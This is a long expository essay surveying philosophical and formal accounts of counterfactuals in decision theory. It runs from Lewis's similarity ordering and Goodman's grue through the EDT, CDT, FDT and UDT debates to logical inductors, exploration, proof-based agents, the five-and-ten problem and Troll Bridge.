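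David Lewis used similarity between possible worlds instead. On his account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the worlds most similar to ours where its antecedent holds. Kit Fine pointed out in 1975 that everyday similarity gives bad results. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a wire fails, preventing the war, is far more like ours than a world in which the war happens, so everyday similarity would make this counterfactual false.

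Lewis replied in 1979 with an order of priorities. The most similar world should first avoid large, widespread violations of our laws of nature, then match our history exactly for as long as possible, and then avoid even small, local violations. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. Nixon's pressing the button requires one small violation, and the wire's failing requires another. The second violation does not make later history match ours exactly, because the button still has his fingerprints on it and he still remembers pressing it. The world with the war is therefore closer.

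Lewis chose these priorities to fit counterfactuals that people already accept, so although they organise our judgements about Nixon and the coin very well, they aren't independent evidence that those judgements are correct. It is also unclear how to extend them to cases where people have no firm judgements, such as what would happen if a program returned a different output.

### Grue and the choice of variables

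Both standards depend on a vocabulary for describing the world, and Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how much the choice of vocabulary can matter. Call something "grue" if someone first examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect the emeralds we find after that date to be green. We can't reject "grue" just because it mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would define "green" in terms of those two words and a date. The same argument applies to the variable "guess differs from coin". A commenter on Nisan's post proposed ordering logical sentences by simplicity, but conceded that the ordering is arbitrary for a similar reason.

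Goodman's own answer was that we project "green" into the future because it is entrenched, meaning that people have a long record of projecting it. Entrenchment is a fact about human practice rather than about emeralds.

Frederick Eberhardt studied the causal version of the problem in *Green and grue causal variables* (2016). Building on a result of Peter Spirtes, he showed that in linear causal models two different sets of variables can describe the same system equally well, and he asked whether simplicity or the possibility of intervening can decide between them. For example, suppose the reading on a bathroom scale is the person's weight plus a small, independent error. In the usual model, the weight causes the reading and the error is noise. A model in which the error causes the reading and the weight is noise fits the same data exactly as well.

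Suppose someone who weighs 70 kg steps on the scale, and it reads 70. In the usual model, she would still weigh 70 kg if a prankster had stuck an "80" over the display. In the other model, the error stays at zero, so she would weigh 80 kg.

We could stick the number on the scale and weigh her on another one, but this test assumes that the sticker changes only the reading. A defender of the odd model can reply that it changed the error too. To rule this out, we need some prior view about which quantities can be changed separately. For scales, we can base that view on long experience, which we lack for a program's other output.

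### Does the world settle it, or our purposes?

Some counterfactuals seem to be matters of fact. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, a forum post, considers a 1,000-ohm resistor with one volt across it and a current of one milliamp. The meters read the same whether the power supply holds the voltage constant or the current constant. If someone had fitted a 2,000-ohm resistor instead, a constant-voltage supply would have given half a milliamp at one volt, while a constant-current supply would have given one milliamp at two volts. The answer depends on the supply, which is part of the circuit, and anyone can check it by swapping the resistor.

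The post treats the choice of which counterfactuals to support as mainly up to us, but some families of questions are more natural than others because a few numbers are enough to answer all of them. For example, an engineer can answer a whole range of questions about a circuit using voltages and resistances. If the engineer also wanted to know the mass of some components, and the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by three, each question would need completely different information. This makes "natural" reasonably objective, since the amount of information needed to answer a family of questions does not depend on anyone's taste.

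A commenter objected that "we can swap the resistor" is itself a counterfactual unless somebody swaps it. The post's author accepted this and concluded that counterfactuals belong in our map of the world, but insisted that a map must match the world to be useful.

Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, gives knowledge and purpose a larger role. In one example, two people each choose A or B, and a predictor knows that both will choose A. The predictor could truthfully tell one of them "the other person will choose A" or "the other person will choose the same as you". She would treat the other's choice as fixed if she heard the first statement, and as changing with her own if she heard the second. The predictor may also tell the two people different things, so that only one of them sees the choices as linked. Leong concludes that such counterfactuals are more about a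 person's knowledge of the world than about the world itself.

Leong proposes using only "raw" counterfactuals, which are models of the world without contradictions. If only one act is consistent with what the agent knows, she erases some of that knowledge. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent who sees the million knows that she will leave the thousand, so she has nothing left to decide. Leong has her forget both her decision and the contents of the box. Two consistent possibilities remain. Either she sees a full box and takes it alone, or she sees an empty one and takes both. The first pays $1,000,000 and the second $1,000, so she should be an agent who takes one box.

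The answer depends on what she forgets. If she forgot her decision and the predictor's accuracy but still remembered seeing the million, she would again have two consistent stories, and taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more. Consistency therefore gives no reason to prefer either way of forgetting. Leong treats knowing what to forget as the central problem, and his method for deciding this is informal.

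He soon gave up the idea that all other notions of counterfactual must derive from the raw kind. He came to see counterfactuals as human constructions, like the identity of a ship whose planks have all been replaced, and to think several definitions could be useful for different purposes. On this view, there is no fact about how arithmetic would have been if 1 + 1 were 3, although we can build models in which we pretend that 1 + 1 is 3. Demski agrees that people construct counterfactuals, but thinks they still have to meet requirements of coherence.

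It is hard to judge notions of a counterfactual by their usefulness without circular reasoning, because how well agents would do with each notion is itself a counterfactual question. Leong accepts this circularity and doesn't regard it as a fatal problem. In *$1000 USD prize*, he offered $1000 for the best response to the idea that counterfactuals make sense only from within the counterfactual perspective.

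The circularity does little harm with coins, because we can compare the records of people who used different rules. It is more serious where no such records exist. An agent that holds "guess differs from coin" fixed will judge, by its own rule, that another agent gained nothing by switching to the right answer.

### Bets on the past and on the laws

The choice of standard can change which act a theory recommends, even when everyone agrees about the physics and the payoffs. Suppose determinism is true, so the past and the laws of nature together fix everything you do. If you had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis's priorities keep the past almost intact and allow a small violation of the laws just before the act. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, calls this the miracles account and notes that causal decision theorists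 nearly always adopt it. It suits them in Newcomb's problem because it holds the contents of the boxes fixed.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised two cases in which it makes CDT recommend the wrong choice. In one, L is a statement of deterministic laws, and you are almost certain that it is true. You must bet on L or against it. The right bet pays $1 and the wrong one pays nothing, so you should obviously bet on L.

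An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose L has a probability of 0.99, you are equally likely to make either bet whether or not L is true, and if L is false, it would be false whichever bet you made. If L is true, making a different bet from the one you are about to make would take a miracle, and L would then be false. You would therefore win by switching to the bet against L and lose by switching to the bet on L. So betting on L wins only if L is true and you actually bet on it, which has a probability of 0.495. Betting against L wins in that same case and also whenever L is false.

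| What the agent holds fixed | Value of betting on L | Value of betting against L |
|---|---|---|
| The past | $0.495 | $0.505 |
| The laws | $0.99 | $0.01 |

McNamara repeats a joke of Cian Dorr's that makes the same point. In it, Frank has spent his career defending L, which is true. On the miracles account, if someone had put a glass of water on his lectern, he would have devoted his whole career to a mistake.

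Ahmed's other case is a bet on the past. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents it as a choice between raising your arm and leaving it down. The payoff depends on P, the statement that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, determines that you leave it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Leave it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

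If you are certain of determinism, you know that leaving your arm down will win $1 and raising it will lose $1. But P is about yesterday, and the miracles account holds yesterday fixed. If *p* is your probability for P, raising your arm is worth 11*p* − 1 and leaving it down is worth 11*p* − 10, so CDT recommends raising it whatever *p* is. Kment likens this to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

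Dorr proposes holding the laws fixed instead and letting the past differ in microscopic ways. This gives the sensible answer in both of Ahmed's cases. But Kment constructs another bet with the same payoffs, on the statement that the laws, whatever they are, determine that you leave your arm down given yesterday's state *as it actually was*. Different laws could change whether this statement is true, but a different past could not. Dorr's standard holds the laws fixed, so CDT again recommends raising your arm.

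An agent also cannot simply hold fixed everything she cannot influence. Brian Hedden observes, in a passage McNamara quotes, that the past and the laws may together entail what she does. Her other acts then contradict the facts she holds fixed, so their utility is undefined. A similar problem arises when we suppose that a program gives a different output, except that supposing different laws at least describes a possible world.

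Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers a semantics that lets us say both that the laws would not have been violated and that the initial conditions would have been the same. Kment instead changes the decision theory, requiring an agent who imagines any act to hold fixed every fact that she is sure her decision does not causally affect. One such fact is that P is false if she raises her arm and true if she leaves it down. Given that fact, she loses $1 by raising it.

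Kment combines two theories. If the unaffected facts leave several acts possible, the agent considers what each act would lead to given those facts, which amounts to CDT. If the unaffected facts determine her act, she should follow EDT. When she doesn't know which situation she is in, she averages the two, with weights that depend on her beliefs about her situation. The drawback is that Kment disagrees with orthodox CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem. He has to restrict the principle that an agent should always prefer an act that does better whatever the state of things outside her influence.

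McNamara keeps CDT's formula but makes what stays fixed depend on context. Ordinary speech gives some support for this. "If Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons" sounds right when we are discussing modern arms, and "he would have used catapults" sounds right when we are discussing Roman ones. McNamara explains this by proposing that some question is salient in each context, and that its answer must be the same in the most similar world as in ours.

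A natural counterfactual holds fixed only things that the act doesn't influence. Suppose that a man offers to "protect" your parked car for $10, and you know that he smashes the windscreens of people who refuse. If you held fixed whether you will find the windscreen smashed, refusing would always look $10 better. The more natural counterfactual holds fixed what kind of man he is.

In the bet on L, the salient question is whether L is true, so McNamara's agent holds L fixed and bets on it. The bet on the past is harder because two questions are salient. If the agent asks only what the past was like, raising her arm is better by $9. She could also ask first whether the laws hold, and ask about the past only if they do not. Given that the laws hold, leaving her arm down wins $1 and raising it loses $1, so she leaves it down. She can describe the payoffs correctly using either question, but she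 can't combine the two, because some combinations of laws and past leave only one act possible. McNamara treats this as an indeterminacy in "most similar". He adds a rule that favors the bet that wins $1, because he finds it very clear that the other bet is irrational.

### Starting from value

McNamara's reliance on that judgement suggests working in the opposite order. The philosopher Andrew Bacon holds that value determines which counterfactual is suitable for deliberation. On this view, we would start with what an act is really worth and look for the reading of "would" that gives that value. This value is how good the act is for the agent in her actual circumstances, so she cannot pick whichever counterfactual suits her.

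Kment similarly thinks the right measure of an act's objective value is the one that best explains what it is rational to do. In one example, you and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses today. Mary is certain to press hers later today, whatever you do. If you press first, you cause the improvement, but you don't care who causes it, so pressing is no better than not pressing. A rule that compares what would happen if you did or didn't press gives this answer, while a rule that counts what an act causes wrongly favors pressing. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) also uses cases with more than one sufficient cause to argue that decisions should be based on counterfactuals rather than causation.

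The method works well for the buttons, because hardly anyone would insist on pressing, but it is less decisive for the bet on the past. Adam Elga points out that the standard argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem also applies to that bet. You cannot influence the past, and raising your arm pays $9 more either way. He thinks that anyone in sympathy with CDT is under some pressure to raise it. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against a related dilemma of Elga's by treating the laws as a kind of predictor and letting the agent's own choice change her beliefs about them. A follower of EDT avoids this difficulty, but also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. These philosophers start from different judgements about which acts are rational, so even if value fixes the right counterfactual, they will disagree about which one that is.

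## What do decision procedures lack without a formal account?

A decision procedure has to return an act, so it can't leave open which counterfactual is the right one, as philosophers can. It needs a value of P(*a* ↪ *o*) for every act it considers, including acts that contradict its own program. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, adds that tossing a coin doesn't avoid the contradiction, because the agent still decides to toss it by a fixed procedure.

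EDT, CDT, FDT and UDT each need an extra input at this point.

### Acts with probability zero

EDT's formula gives 0/0 for any act that the agent knows it won't do, so a probability distribution alone isn't enough to evaluate every act. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that EDT leaves such acts out of the comparison. As the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn noticed in 1977, the agent's expectations about itself can then determine what it does. If it is certain that it will take a $1 bill and leave a $100 bill, taking the $1 is the only act it can evaluate, so it takes the $1.

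The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, noting that many people, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have denied that conditional probabilities must be undefined when the condition has probability zero. Even if the value of taking the $100 were undefined, he sees no reason to conclude that $1 is better. Both points seem right, but if the conditional probability is no longer a ratio of two other probabilities, someone has to specify it separately, and the rest of the distribution hardly constrains its value.

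One could instead make sure that the agent is never quite certain what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find this unsatisfactory because the conditional probabilities can be well defined but still misleading. In one version of their example, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and an agent hit by a ray needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent nearly always takes the $1, then a ray has struck in nearly every case where it takes the $100. Taking the $100 is then worth about −$900, so the agent takes the $1 and its beliefs remain accurate.

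The same weakness can cost much more. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent's choice finds out whether there is a scandal. He then asks for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. Once the request arrives, paying proves that there is no scandal, so an agent following EDT pays. It will receive the request whenever there is no scandal, and its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent that refuses expects to lose $0.6 million. EDT therefore lacks both a value for 0/0 and a way to decide which correlations with an act should survive when the agent supposes that it does something else.

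### Where the graph comes from

Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps only the correlations that the act causes. To apply this rule, the agent needs a causal graph in which its act is a single node. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "underspecified" because a detailed description of a computer contains transistors and no node for "the agent's action". Someone has to draw a boundary around the right transistors, which is hard if the agent runs on several machines. Treating the act as one node may also discard important details. For example, choosing some acts might take so much computation that the machine overheats.

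These problems concern physical things, and Pearl has explained how to infer the causal arrows between them from observation and experiment. Logical facts come with no such arrows, and nobody can change a digit of π to see what else changes. An agent that follows CDT and bets on the digit can reasonably assume that its bet doesn't affect the digit. It is much less clear what the agent should assume when the logical fact is the output of its own program and something else in the world also runs that program.

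### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each knows that the other is identical, and they choose once, without communicating. One agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent and its copy both cooperate. By defecting, the agent would have received 3 if we hold the copy's act fixed, or 1 if we hold fixed that the two acts match.

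An agent following CDT holds the copy's act fixed, because neither act causes the other. If *p* is the agent's probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects. An agent following FDT or UDT instead holds fixed that the two acts match. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates. EDT gives the same values as long as the agent hasn't already ruled out one of the acts.

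As with the coin and the guess, the choice is between holding a thing fixed and holding a relation fixed. Holding the relation fixed was clearly silly for the coin, but many people think it is the only sensible option for the copy, since one program can't return two different answers to the same question. Lewis, Joyce and other causal decision theorists, however, defend defection, and Schwarz agrees with them.

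Even a single agent that follows CDT can answer both ways. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and each would get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it leaves its program alone. Its preferences are the same, but it now treats the copy's decision as independent of its own. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility doesn't pick out a best act without a method for constructing counterfactuals.

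### What depends on an algorithm's output

FDT needs an account of what varies with the output of the agent's algorithm, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators that add the same numbers are related in this way even if they have no common cause. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies down what a calculator displays, her writing also depends on the sum.

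Correlation alone doesn't determine what would happen under a counterfactual. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours match as perfectly as the sums do, so a table of probabilities for colours and sums wouldn't show that only the colours match by coincidence.

To turn the idea into a procedure, Yudkowsky and Soares first write down an operator called "true", which takes a logical sentence and changes the agent's probabilities to represent the scenario where that sentence holds. The agent would choose the act *a* that maximises

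E(V | true(FDT(P, *x*) = *a*)),

where V is utility, P is the agent's probability distribution and *x* is what it has observed. They admit that "it's not clear how to define" this operator. They avoid the need for it by taking as given a graph of logical as well as causal dependence, with a node for the algorithm's output. They call working out how to infer such dependence from evidence "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory".

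The graph would have to show where the agent's algorithm appears, and Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent is to recognise it when the opponent's version is in another programming language or is deliberately obscure. Partial copies are harder still. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the graph represents this correctly, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the opponent matched the agent less than 75 per cent of the time, defecting would be better. The agent therefore needs to know how strongly the opponent's act depends on its own output. Most opponents won't contain an instruction to copy the agent. They will have a rough model of it, and nobody has a general rule for how that model's output would differ if the agent had done something that was logically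 impossible for it to do.

### Are the counterfactuals it needs easier than the general case?

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles is FDT's "main drawback" compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to evaluate only some impossible suppositions, such as how a predictor's prediction would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output. "This task may be easier," they write, and people seem to manage it, since they can notice that someone is predicting them and take this into account.

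Schwarz is not reassured. As far as he knows, "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions", and he gives three reasons for concern.

He begins with proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime will accept anything that follows, including a contradiction. If an agent treated its own output in the same way, it would have to accept both that box B would be empty if FDT recommended taking both boxes and that box B would contain a million. Restricting the questions doesn't help, because a contradiction implies every answer to a narrow question too. The twin prime example doesn't help much either. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so mathematicians who suppose it false aren't supposing something they know to be impossible. An agent that is still deliberating is in a similar position, but only until it works out its own output.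 A graph would avoid the problem, since setting a node and following the arrows is not the same as deducing consequences, but this solution depends on having the graph.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised probabilities would obey the probability axioms. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. This problem seems less damaging for agents that are uncertain about logic, because a logical inductor's prices at any finite stage can also violate the axioms. But the problem does count against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT satisfies Joyce's representation theorem, which assumes coherent probabilities.

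His remaining worry is whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different output in this problem may hold fixed what FDT outputs in other problems. Suppose the agent's copy plays the same prisoner's dilemma, except that its payoffs are all one cent higher. The two programs have different inputs, so their outputs are separate mathematical facts. If the agent treats them as unrelated, it will defect against its copy because of a one-cent difference. If it treats them as linked, it needs to know how closely, and it might sometimes choose an act because a different act would be advantageous in a different problem.

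Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose something possible instead, namely that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a related idea, in which the agent imagines running another program while the predictor still models the old one. But if the agent imagines that it had been a different kind of agent all along, a good predictor would have noticed by ordinary means. This supposition works for Newcomb's problem, and for copies made after the agent acquired its character. It doesn't work for two identical programs written independently, because if one had been different, the other would have stayed the same. Anyone who thinks those two programs should cooperate still needs the impossible supposition.

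### UDT and false statements about its own output

An agent that ignores its observations, as UDT requires, can still know its own code. To compare policies by expected utility, it has to evaluate each policy π on the assumption that its algorithm A returns π. This assumption is mathematically false for all but one policy. An agent that has worked out which one is true gives the others probability zero, and so faces the same difficulty as EDT. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than its actual output, and how this would affect every other algorithm. They acknowledge that "no fully satisfactory formalization" of logical counterfactuals exists, and they are not certain that these questions are meaningful.

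UDT also needs a prior that the agent can go back to. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes an agent that can take 5 or 10 after learning a random bit. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a bonus of about 100 if a powerful predictor is confident that the agent would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. An agent that always takes the 10 gets 10. An agent that takes the 10 on a 1 and the 5 on a 0 gets 110 half the time and 5 the other half, for an average of 57.5. UDT recommends the second policy because the agent evaluates it from before it saw the bit. When the agent's uncertainty is logical, it is not clear what prior to go back to, because a logical inductor's beliefs don't come from updating a fixed prior on evidence. Garrabrant says nobody knows how to combine UDT with logical induction.

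### Exploration, and a predictor that cannot see it

The usual fix is exploration, taking each act with a small probability ε so that conditional expectations stay defined. Without it, a logical inductor's estimate for an act the agent never takes can stay wrong forever, because bets that depend on the act are called off and nobody loses money on them. The agent can then keep choosing $5 over $10, which is called the five-and-ten problem. According to *Musings on Exploration*, a forum post, decision theories based on proofs also contain an implicit form of exploration.

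In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any act to which the inductor assigns a probability below ε. The inductor can't keep the probability below ε for long, since traders would profit from betting on the act, so the agent explores at a rate of about ε, at times the inductor can't predict. Bets on the act now sometimes pay out, and the estimates improve. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent then takes the $10 nearly every time. The drawback is that an agent that makes many decisions will occasionally do something disastrous on purpose.

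Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. The agent can now take an act either because it judged the act best or because it was exploring, and the consequences may differ. By exploring, it learns what happens when it takes the act unpredictably.

This matters in a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction for itself. An earlier post by Nisan, *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, states it for a logical inductor. On day *n*, the predictor uses the inductor's probabilities from the day before, and the agent's utility is

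U = 10⁶ × (the predictor's probability that the agent takes one box) + 10³ if the agent takes both.

Suppose the agent reliably takes one box. The prediction is then close to 1, and taking one box is worth about 10⁶. The agent would stay with this choice if taking both boxes looked worth about 10³, as it would be for an agent known to take both. But this agent takes both boxes only when it explores, and the predictor can't predict when it will explore. The prediction is therefore still close to 1 when the agent explores, so the agent learns that taking both boxes is worth 10⁶ + 10³. It then starts taking both, which contradicts the supposition.

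With an exploration rate of 1 per cent, the values that the agent learns are as follows:

| What the agent usually does | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes looks $1,000 better in either row, so the agent settles in the lower row and typically receives $11,000. It began by following EDT, but exploration has made it reason like a follower of CDT, holding the prediction fixed. Exploration supplies the missing counterfactual, but nobody chose that counterfactual for being the right one. A causal decision theorist may be content with the result, but someone who preferred EDT because it recommends taking one box will not be.

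Garrabrant shows that the same failure occurs even if the predictor has exactly the agent's own beliefs, since those beliefs don't reveal when the agent will explore. It also occurs in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Random defections go unpunished because the opponent doesn't foresee them, so the agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it. The problem disappears if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee the exploration, because the agent then finds a nearly empty box whenever it explores by taking both boxes. This suggests making exploration easier to foresee, and *Predictable Exploration* proposes basing it on an inductor that has run for less time. Nisan's post makes a similar proposal. He later added a warning that the proposal has major flaws, but this doesn't affect his statement of the problem.

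### Decisions that are unaffected

Most everyday decisions involve none of this. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT give identical values whenever the act correlates with other things only by causing them, leaving aside the agent's own algorithm. In Topper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner on a grid can move in four directions or suck up dirt. Conditional on moving right, the robot expects to be one square further right, and nothing else changes. Drawing the graph for CDT or FDT is just as easy. Betting on a distant digit of π is usually simple too. If the agent's choice of bet gives it no information about the digit, a bet on 7 wins with probability of about 10 per cent under all three theories.

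The gap also doesn't arise for agents outside their environment, as in the traditional models that Demski and Garrabrant contrast with embedded agents. Such an agent knows the function from acts to outcomes, so it can find out what another act would do by evaluating the function for that act. No contradiction follows, because the function doesn't contain the agent.

That leaves cases where something else in the world copies or predicts the agent, and there is disagreement about how common they are. Soares and Fallenstein think they arise whenever others have even partial knowledge of how an agent decides, as when programmers can predict an artificial agent 90 per cent of the time. Schwarz accepts that situations resembling blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma with a twin are common, but he would handle them by changing what the agent cares about. If the agent values its copy's payoff as much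 as its own, cooperating is worth 3 + *p* and defecting 2 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates. An agent that follows CDT then cooperates without supposing anything impossible. The same agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which has no other payoff for it to care about. Schwarz accepts this because he thinks Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

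## Can an agent do without counterfactuals about its own action?

Schwarz avoids impossible suppositions by changing what the agent wants. Other proposals keep the agent's goals but change how it reasons, so that it never has to ask what would happen if its program returned something it doesn't return. The simplest uses material implication. An agent that knows it won't take the $1 can derive anything from "I take the $1". But if it hasn't yet worked out its choice, "if I take the $1, I get $1" is informative, and the agent may be able to prove it.

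### Choosing by proof

Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm of this kind called proof-based UDT. It takes a program E for the environment, the agent's own program A, a finite list of policies, and a list of outcomes ordered from best to worst. It goes through the outcomes in order and checks for each policy π whether Peano Arithmetic proves "if A returns π, then E returns this outcome". The agent adopts the first policy for which there is a proof. Peano Arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it is strong enough to prove facts about what programs do.

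In one example, a researcher has a copy of the agent's code and a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will then pay him $100 million to disarm it. The agent refuses to pay, because there is a proof that refusing leads to its best outcome, which is to lose nothing. The researcher's prediction depends on the same program as the agent's choice, so he foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus. If the agent were going to pay, he would foresee that too and release it.

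Nobody had to draw a graph or mark where the agent's algorithm appears. Any proof about E has to account for those places, even if one copy of the algorithm is in another programming language. This answers one of the main complaints about FDT, as long as the proofs exist and mean what they seem to mean.

### The five-and-ten problem

The trouble appears when an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In the version by Demski and Garrabrant, the universe is a program U that runs the agent A and pays out whatever A takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A takes the 5, U pays *x*, and if A takes the 10, U pays *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and take the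 10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect Peano Arithmetic to be able to prove, for any statement P, that if P has a proof then P is true. Löb showed that it can do this only for statements it can already prove. If □ means "it is provable that", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

To show that P has a proof, it is enough to prove that P is true if it has one. Let P be the statement "if A takes the 5, U pays 5, and if A takes the 10, U pays 0".

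1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent eventually finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
3. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of A and U, so Peano Arithmetic can prove this too.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

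The agent has made no logical mistake. "If A takes the 10, U pays 0" is true, but only because A doesn't take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of this statement spurious. Thinking for longer doesn't help, and the agent never finds out what the 10 pays because it never takes it. People can have equally absurd thoughts, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the 5", but these do no harm because they are about the worse bill.

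This agent is a little contrived, because it takes the 5 if it finds a proof of the right form and the 10 by default. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what the two acts pay, and would look at short proofs first. It would take the 10, because the non-spurious proof is very short. But the spurious proof is short too, and it doesn't get much longer when the universe becomes more complicated. If we replace U with a convoluted program that always pays the same amounts, the agent finds the spurious proof first. Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation doesn't help much either. If it is 95 per cent sure that it faces this problem, the same argument can still apply within that 95 per cent.

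### Taking the act you have proved you won't take

The usual repair is the "chicken rule", under which the agent immediately takes any act it proves it will not take. This breaks the spurious argument at step 2. Suppose again that P is provable, so that one can prove that taking the 10 pays 0. One can also easily prove that taking the 10 pays 10. Together these proofs show that the agent doesn't take the 10, so under the chicken rule it takes the 10. A proof of P would no longer make P true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

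Proof-based UDT gets the same protection without an explicit rule. It could take the 5 to get the best outcome only if there were a proof that taking the 5 pays 10. Since taking the 5 obviously pays 5, such a proof would also prove that the agent doesn't take the 5. But the agent would then take it, which contradicts the proof. So if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the agent takes the 10.

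Both versions work by keeping the agent ignorant of its own choice until it chooses. They also depend on the consistency of arithmetic, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove if it is consistent. An agent with an inconsistent logic could prove that it won't take some disastrous action, and the chicken rule would then make it take that action.

Soares and Fallenstein describe other limitations of proof-based UDT. To determine whether a proof exists, it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever stops. They excuse this because they want to define the best choice, not build a machine that finds it. A more serious limitation is that the algorithm can identify a good policy only if there is a proof of what the policy leads to, and there may be no such proof if the environment involves chance.

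The algorithm can also do badly because it predicts too well. In a game from Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the algorithm is a powerful predictor writes 9. The algorithm predicts this and writes 1, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9.

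The algorithm also fails as a general account of what would have happened. Suppose High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1, and we apply the algorithm to a different program that always returns Low. We can easily prove that this program doesn't return Med, and therefore that if it returns Med, it gets 3. The algorithm may then rank Med as the program's best option. The algorithm avoids this mistake for its own choices because it acts on whatever it finds, but the fixed program returns Low regardless. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

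### Troll Bridge

An agent that follows the chicken rule can reach strange conclusions even about its own choices. The forum post *Troll Bridge* gives an example and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying off the bridge, and −10 if the troll blows up the bridge. The troll does this if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the purely logical version, this means that the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent.

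The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility. It can easily prove that staying gives 0, so it crosses only if it has proved that crossing gives 10 or 0. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can then reason as follows.

1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Since it crosses, it must have found a proof that crossing gives 10 or 0.
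3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But arithmetic can also check the steps by which the agent's program decided to cross, and so proves that it does cross. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if B is provable, then crossing gives −10, which is what B states.
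7. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.
8. The agent has now proved that crossing gives −10 and staying gives 0, so it stays.

Staying is defensible for an agent that acts only on proof, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. Its reason for staying is much harder to accept. It should presumably be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain the bridge would explode, as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. *Troll Bridge* compares this to how EDT handles the smoking lesion, since the agent avoids crossing only because crossing would be a sign of a fault in its logic.

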